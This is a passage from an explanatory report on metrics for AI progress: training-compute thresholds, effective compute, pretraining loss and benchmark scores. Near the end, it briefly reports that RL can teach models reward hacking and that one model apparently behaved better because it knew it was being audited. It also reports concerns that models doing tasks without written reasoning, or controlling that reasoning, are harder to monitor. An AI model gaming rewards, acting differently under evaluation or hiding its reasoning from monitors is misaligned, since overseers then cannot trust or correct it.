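| Executive Order 14110; Epoch AI's estimates | Pretraining and later stages | $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| EU AI Act | Pretraining, later stages and synthetic data | $1.15 \times 10^{25}$ |

The model exceeds $10^{25}$ only under the European rule.

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", causes larger discrepancies. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Regulators typically count only the student's training. Including the teacher's would make DistilBERT's total more than 30 times as large, but doing this for every student would count the same teacher repeatedly. The legal totals also leave out the compute used to train the separate reward models that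 often grade answers in RL.

None of these rules covers the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. A model can often do better on a hard problem by working on it longer, with no change in its training compute. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they used on any task during training. The same trained model can therefore vary widely in capability, depending on how much compute its user is willing to use. Tools widen the range further, and Google DeepMind and Epoch AI show that OpenAI's o3 performs much better with them than without.

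### What outsiders can see

Few developers publish how much compute they used to train a model, and outsiders can't count the operations by buying access to it, as they could count the transistors in a chip they bought. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, points out that most of the figures in the best-known chart of training compute are Epoch AI's indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 30 is a little over two years of growth.

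Many models have no estimate of training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that half of the models are missing from the chart, including almost every leading model of the past year. The developers know the numbers and could publish them immediately. Bachler wants them to do so because forecasts depend on how much progress comes from added compute. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so progress that relies on ever more compute may slow, while progress from better methods need not.

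In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many of the models used considerably less than $10^{26}$. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

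The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than a fifth as many operations to train.

In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier estimate of the training compute for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The earlier estimate of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations assumed about 50,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers, but Nesov now thinks 25,000 working with 16-bit numbers is more likely. Half the chips at half the speed would perform a quarter of the operations, or about $7.5 \times 10^{25}$. Nesov also notes that Kaplan's statement covers most but not all Claude models, so the largest, such as Mythos, may well have used more than $10^{26}$.

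### Compute as a resource and as a filter

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic's spending on compute is consistent with this. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts it at nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from \$433 million in all of 2023. Much of a developer's compute goes into serving customers, generating data and running experiments, and is not counted in any single model's training total.

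Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to $L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is the compute available for research. With the same labour, four times as much compute would give about 1.9 times as much progress. If this is roughly right, compute and better algorithms are not really rival explanations, since research compute produces much of the improvement in algorithms. The relevant measure is then a company's total research compute, which describes the company rather than any one model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute.

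Regulators can use training compute to filter models even though it measures capability imprecisely, as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI list compute's faults but still expect the most advanced capabilities to appear among the models with the largest compute budgets. Other measures track risk better but, as Heim and Koessler point out, are harder to obtain early.

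Kaplan's disclosure means that a threshold of $10^{26}$ would have excluded some models that advanced the frontier. He also thinks that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ in a single run, even without slowing its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$. That would probably cover today's frontier models, but also many far from the frontier. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above would qualify with only 60% more training text. Heim and Koessler foresaw this difficulty. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring smaller developers within its scope, which is a reason to raise it.

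## Effective compute

Training compute does not change when a developer finds a better way to use it. Researchers therefore often multiply it by a factor for better methods and call the product effective compute:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = m \times C, \qquad m = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the physical training compute and $C_{\text{old}}$ is the compute an older method would need for the same result. If a new method reaches a result with $10^{24}$ operations and the old one would need $5 \times 10^{24}$, the efficiency multiplier $m$ is 5.

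Effective compute combines the causes of progress into one growth rate, which makes it attractive to anyone looking for a law. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times in the compute a dollar buys, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, rounded down to tenfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would double about every 3.6 months.

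### From image recognition to language

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured efficiency gains since AlexNet, which set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They counted the operations needed to train later networks to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network from 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. At a higher accuracy, the doubling time was 17 months, which suggested that the choice of target might not matter much. They multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold in six years.

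The measured gain depended on the starting point. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. The task mattered even more. Efficiency in machine translation had improved 61-fold in three years, doubling every six months.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate statistically. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text, and fitted an equation of this form:

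$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

$L$ is the loss, $Y$ is the year of publication, and $N$ and $D$ are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. Without the exponential factors, the equation is a scaling law, which relates the loss to the size of the model and its training text. With these factors, a model published later has a lower loss than an earlier one of the same size, and Ho and colleagues attribute that improvement to better methods.

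Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compounded over ten years, the central estimate gives a gain of about 20,000-fold, and the interval gives a range from about 340-fold to 100 million-fold. They warned against such extrapolation because they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

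Their equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found, in one variant of its analysis, a 186-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after allowing for the developer and for progress shared across the industry. That shared progress was only 11-fold in total.

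### The sixfold estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score calculated from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score $S$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The slope $k$ is how much more compute helps, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since models of one generation share the same methods and data. The average slope was 0.168. They then calculated $b$ for models at the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

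$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result is very sensitive to the slope. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a fourfold gain per year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models give a 20-fold gain. Together, their confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Estimates from 2026 have not narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of a two- to sixfold gain per year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, guesses that the gain is around tenfold a year with post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) included. His 80% interval is 2 to 50. Any constant rate may also be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham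 (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Ho still thinks that several-fold progress each year is likely, because different estimation methods and statements from AI companies agree. Some fairly direct evidence comes from OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho infers a two- to fivefold gain each year from the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models. AI methods have almost certainly improved greatly, but a unit of effective compute needs a multiplier with a definite value, and better data on the models would not be enough to supply one.

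### A multiplier that depends on scale

Suppose that loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$ under an old method and $C^{-0.055}$ under a new one, with the same constant in front. The old method matches the new one when

$$C_{\text{old}}^{-0.05} = C^{-0.055}, \quad\text{so}\quad C_{\text{old}} = C^{1.1} \quad\text{and}\quad m = \frac{C^{1.1}}{C} = C^{0.1}$$

The multiplier is 100 at $10^{20}$ operations and about 316 at $10^{25}$, so no single number describes the gain from the new method. The multiplier also grows even without new inventions. If developers keep using the new method and increase their compute fivefold a year, $m$ rises by about 17% a year, since $5^{0.1} \approx 1.17$. A statistician who assumed that methods improve with time would record this growth as algorithmic progress.

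Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and replacing newer components with older ones. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, gave 21.7-fold, but the combined changes improved efficiency only 7.9-fold.

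They then compared LSTMs and transformers at different scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to about $10^{22}$ operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain from all the innovations they considered was 3,360-fold. Two changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers (352-fold) and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text (3.7-fold). At $10^{16}$ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought.

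The 3,360-fold figure is much less certain than the experimental results. The LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, so the figure depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods alone would not explain.

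Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence as conclusive against a model in which capability tracks compute multiplied by a separate factor for algorithms. It also explains why scale dependence need not limit future progress. Developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up, and they might look for other kinds if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers past scale dependence only weak evidence against extrapolating from past algorithmic progress. These are good reasons not to predict a slowdown from Gundlach's results alone, but they do not show that algorithmic improvements multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale.

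Scale dependence also makes the choice of the older method important, whereas counting a chip's transistors requires no reference chip. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token and receive more training compute every year. Their multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Comparisons with LSTMs could therefore continue to show rapid algorithmic progress long after developers had stopped finding better methods.

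### Which result has to match

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much the multiplier depends on the result being matched. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the two models had about the same pretraining loss, and that much of o3's advantage came from RL. If effective compute means the compute an older method would have needed to reach the same loss, the two models have about the same amount.

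On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, however, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. With the average slope of 0.168, this difference of 0.74 corresponds to $e^{0.74/0.168}$, or about 80 times as much effective compute. The LLaMA 2 slope gives 40 times as much, and the LLaMA 3.1 slope gives nearly 500 times.

Developers can also shift their efforts from one kind of result to another. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* (2025) puts overall algorithmic progress at about 4.5-fold a year and progress in loss alone at somewhat less than threefold. It attributes the gap partly to companies having turned to RL and to data that improves performance on tasks more than it improves loss.

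Better data is probably a large part of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Ho finds it plausible. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that their algorithms differ enough to explain such a gap.

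Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's published methods on each year's public text collections. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold total that multiplying the two would suggest. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem solving would give very different numbers. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room for more text of mixed quality.

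Distillation can also make training look more efficient than it is, because researchers usually count only the student model's compute and leave out the teacher's. These gains don't necessarily advance the frontier. Epoch AI explains that if the largest model so far took $10^{25}$ operations to train, imitating it lets developers reproduce its capabilities with less compute, but doesn't help them reach higher capabilities with another $10^{25}$ operations.

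The main estimates therefore measure different things, even though all of them are multipliers per year:

| Source | What has to match | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with LSTMs, at a growing scale | 2.1 |
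| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, at $10^{19}$ operations | 1.57 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Overall capability, with post-training | 10 |

Over five years, the lowest rate compounds to about 10-fold and the highest to 100,000-fold. Even estimates that agree closely can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates with halving times of about 6 to 8 months describe three different processes. Two concern the cost of training, and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which falls mostly because small models learn from larger ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nevertheless pools estimates of training efficiency with an estimate of the third kind, a 3.22-fold yearly fall in the hardware-adjusted price of a given score on GPQA Diamond.

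### A safety rule based on effective compute

Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training runs. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

A large gain in capability could fall below the fourfold trigger, depending on how Anthropic measured effective compute. The interval looks cautious on the Rosetta Stone scale, where it corresponds to $0.168 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.23$ points, less than a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the policy gave loss on a test set as an example of what to track, and by that measure a step like the one from GPT-4o to o3 would not have set off a test, while the 80-fold rise implied by benchmark scores would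 have set off three. Only the three-month schedule would have required a test whichever measure Anthropic used.

Correcting for post-training would have required knowing the size of its gains, which nobody knew well. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's policy gave an informal estimate of threefold a year, with no reasoning behind it. Early reasoning models alone brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

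In October 2024, Anthropic tied the fourfold threshold to performance on automated tests in areas relevant to serious risks. It also required a new assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, instead requires Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

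## Pretraining loss and perplexity

Several estimates of effective compute match models by their pretraining loss. A forecaster could instead plot the loss itself over time, without choosing an older method for comparison. Loss follows a more regular pattern than the other candidate metrics, so developers can predict it quite accurately from the size of a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own figures in late 2026, which can be used to check how closely loss tracks capability in frontier models.

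### From probabilities to loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate its loss on a text of $n$ tokens, evaluators look up the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. The perplexity is $e^L$.

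Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model has read the word "I" and predicts the other three words one at a time:

| Token | Probability | $-\ln p$ | $-\log_2 p$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| Average | | 2.07 | 2.99 |

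The loss is 2.07, so the perplexity is $e^{2.07}$, or about 7.9. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about eight equally likely tokens. A model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

The last column shows the connection with compression. An efficient code needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a token of probability $p$, so these three words take about 9 bits if the recipient has the same model, compared with 176 bits when stored as 22 plain characters of 8 bits each. A model that predicts text better can therefore also compress it better, and a model with half the loss can compress the same text into half the space. This makes ratios of loss meaningful for compression, though not for capability.

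### Why loss is so regular

For models trained with similar methods and data, loss usually follows a curve like this:

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is training compute, and $k$ and $\alpha$ depend on the methods and data. $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "I really like". Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above $E$ by $10^{-\alpha}$. OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

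One reason loss falls smoothly is that it gives partial credit. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, even though in the first case the model would still almost always choose a wrong token. Loss is also averaged over many tokens, so sudden improvements on particular kinds of text blend into a smooth curve.

A simple model shows how a power law could arise. Suppose that text contains many separate patterns, and that the $j$-th most common pattern matters for a share of tokens proportional to $j^{-(1+a)}$. A model that has learned the $n$ most common patterns still makes errors on the rest, whose total share is proportional to

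$$\sum_{j>n} j^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

Each doubling of $n$ then removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Real training is surely messier, but rare patterns need more text and larger models than common ones.

The scaling law also implies that progress should slow when compute grows at a steady rate. Suppose that $E$ is 0.5, the rest of the loss starts at 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. If compute grows fivefold a year, the loss falls by 0.031 in the first year, 0.029 in the second and 0.026 in the third. The decline can speed up only if compute grows faster or developers find better methods or data.

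### OpenAI's case for loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on very large amounts of data. On this view, the key to understanding AI progress is how fast compressors improve. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by loss and to use loss in shared safety standards.

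According to 机器之心's summary of his reasons, loss combines a wide range of abilities into one number and doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and they can measure it before the RL stage, which may carry risks of its own.

Loss also has an advantage over training compute because it falls when developers find better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi (2026), quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute. METR's Ajeya Cotra called loss a natural metric to track and create limits around.

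OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has reached 0.732.

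GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it about 47% (these are geometric means, $e^{-L}$). Ten percentage points seems a small difference between an early chatbot and a frontier model of 2026, and judging its practical importance requires looking at what the models can do.

### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

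The first line averages a steep fall in loss and a long plateau. Most of the fall happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and thezvi notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A forecaster who fitted the curve at the end of 2025 would have missed the faster fall that followed. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732, reaching 0.70 would take two and a half months at the new rate and nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

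机器之心 reports that METR puts the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times and observes that Epoch's index has not sped up as much. So a given drop in loss corresponded to a different gain in measured capability after the break than before it.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its held-out code set is small. Ord has also pointed out that developers have focused more on code when training recent models, which would improve their predictions of OpenAI's code more than their predictions of text in general. The date of the code could also matter, because an old model may do badly on code that uses tools released after its training. Both effects would exaggerate the improvement, though neither obviously explains a sharp bend in early 2026.

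Anthropic's figures make a pure artefact less likely. In Kaplan's response to Pachocki, loss also falls faster in 2026, on different text and for different models. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times as fast, well short of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration. The acceleration would be smaller without the three unreleased models, since the best released one, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. Anthropic's test text is also its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), so the comparison doesn't remove Ord's worry about code.

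Open-weight models provide a better check, because outsiders can measure their loss on any text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* calculated the loss of 19 such models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the main result was the same whichever set he used. This suggests that code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general. But Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models, so he cannot rule out that OpenAI's small dataset is unusual in some way.

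### Comparing one laboratory with another

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. Claude 1 had a lower loss in 2023 (0.313) than OpenAI's best model in late 2026 (0.732), although Claude 1 is not the better model.

The units differ because each tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, splits it differently. Suppose two models compress a 400-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 100 tokens and the second's splits it into 80, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.125. The second model looks 25% worse only because its tokens are longer. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) raises this as an objection to using loss in regulation.

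Bits per byte solves this problem. It divides the total loss by the size of the text instead of by the number of tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{nL}{B\ln 2}$$

Here $B$ is the number of bytes in the text. Both models in the example have about 0.32 bits per byte.

The same correction may matter within OpenAI's own series. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company replaced its tokenizer with one with about twice as many possible tokens, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens and a higher loss on each. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the plateau could hide some progress between those two models.

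Bits per byte does not make losses comparable when they are measured on different texts. Any model will find repetitive code easier to predict than a novel. Laboratories would have to use the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data. Rivals would find it hard to train on OpenAI's private code, but they can't test their models on it either. An outside body could test every company's models on a secret text if the companies gave it access to the pretrained versions.

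### Equal loss, unequal capability

Even a perfectly comparable loss would describe only the pretrained model. Kaplan set OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index:

| Model | Loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
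| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher on AECI than the first. If a point on AECI represents about as much progress as a point on Epoch's public index, which rises by 14 points a year, that gain equals nine months of progress at the frontier. The loss also barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, a step equal to about a year and a half of progress.

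GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper bound. A good pretrained model has at least a certain level of capability, and RL can add much more.

OpenAI (2025) reported using ten times as much compute for o3's RL training as in its earlier work, and said that performance kept improving with more RL compute, as it had with pretraining compute. Between o1 and o3, the AECI score rose by 6.5 points, while the loss fell by only 0.002. Letting a model reason at length before it answers often improves its answers but doesn't lower the loss.

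Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them accelerated when reasoning models arrived, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss was almost flat in that period, so a forecaster who watched only that loss would have missed the acceleration that began in 2024.

Epoch AI's evidence also gives some support to those who prefer loss. The three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and RL works best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning tasks in which models get five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Perhaps loss tracks something broader that RL improves less. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data on that measure from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration. People also pay for programming,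 so a measure of progress should include it.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models happens at constant loss. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its tokenizer-adjusted loss and its release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier, so about 52% of the trend (95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) did not require better prediction. The data cover only reasoning models released over 18 months. The share depends on where developers put their effort. At OpenAI, nearly all the gain between GPT-4o and o3 came at constant loss, while in 2026 much more of the gain probably came from pretraining.

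### Loss as a limit

These differences would have practical consequences under Pachocki's proposal. If laboratories had agreed not to let the loss on OpenAI's test fall below 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model.

Pachocki called for limits based on loss and other measurements, which weakens this objection. A limit can also be useful without stopping all progress. If Ivanov's result applied to frontier companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, which Ivanov says may even be the right amount. He is unsure that the result would apply, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

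Kaplan next objects that a developer could raise the measured loss without making the final product worse. 机器之心 describes several ways to do this. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do so. They could add other goals to the training, or use a method that doesn't predict the next token. They could also leave the test text in a different format from the training data. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Whenever a Z comes next, it gives the right token a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

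This is Goodhart's law in reverse, since the firm wants a bad score. Kaplan points out that a bad score would do the firm almost no harm, because customers don't choose models by their loss. To get a bad score on an index of finished models, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. A limit could have this effect even if developers didn't intend to cheat, as long as they chose the method with the higher loss among those that work about equally well.

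Kaplan also argues that capping pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier RL, and that this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means. The company compared four models that had gone through the same round of later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

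Four models are not much evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was under evaluation, so it may have behaved better because of the audit.

On the other side, OpenAI has found that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and it worries that this makes stronger pretrained models harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this and adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. But he says the models used as monitors will improve too, and he still thinks capping only pretraining is the greater risk. The evidence seems too thin to settle which kind of training is safer, but it does show that a limit on loss would change how companies build their models as well as how fast.

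### Which abilities appear at which loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Within one company, when models share the same test text and get similar later training, a lower loss usually means a better starting point. It is harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said of OpenAI's graph in a post that thezvi quotes, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

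Because loss is averaged over tokens, equal falls in loss can come with very different gains in ability, which makes it difficult to predict ability from loss. Imagine a mathematical proof of 1,000 tokens in which one token is the decisive step. If a model raises its probability for that token from 0.01 to 0.5, its average loss on the proof falls by $\ln(50)/1000$, or about 0.004. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model raised its probability for every token from 0.9 to about 0.9035, but that would hardly help it find the proof.

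Small reductions in loss can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 0.99 succeeds 37% of the time. Raising that probability to 0.999 raises the success rate to 90%, but lowers the average loss on those steps by only about 0.009, which would be hard to notice on OpenAI's graph.

Pachocki made his observation about mathematics after a model had produced the results. His forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is more useful because it gives a definite range in advance, but the "further transformative capabilities" he predicts could mean almost anything. Nobody has an equivalent of Dennard's rules for loss. A developer can use scaling laws to predict the loss of a larger training run, but still has to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

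## Benchmark scores

Developers mostly learn what a finished model can do by running it on benchmarks, and they usually publish the scores when they release it. Scores are closer to what users care about than compute or loss, because they depend on whether the model completed a task. But the share of questions a model answers correctly is not the same as how much ability it has.

### From answers to a percentage

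FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, has a simple scoring rule. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model may reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. With $x_i$ as the points for problem $i$, the score on $n$ problems is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

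SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is also scored all-or-nothing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each problem comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests that will grade its change. Some of those tests fail until the issue is fixed, and others check that the change breaks nothing else. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

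Benchmark scores are on a ratio scale of questions answered correctly, but the ratio between two models' scores depends on the choice of questions. If model A answers 20 out of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 40, B's score is twice A's. If the testers add 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the scores become 60% and 70%, and B's score is only a sixth higher than A's, although neither model has changed.

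ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that older vulnerabilities had appeared in the models' training data, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. Astra's score is about 1.3 times Sol's on the first version and about 7 times on the second.

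### Floors and ceilings

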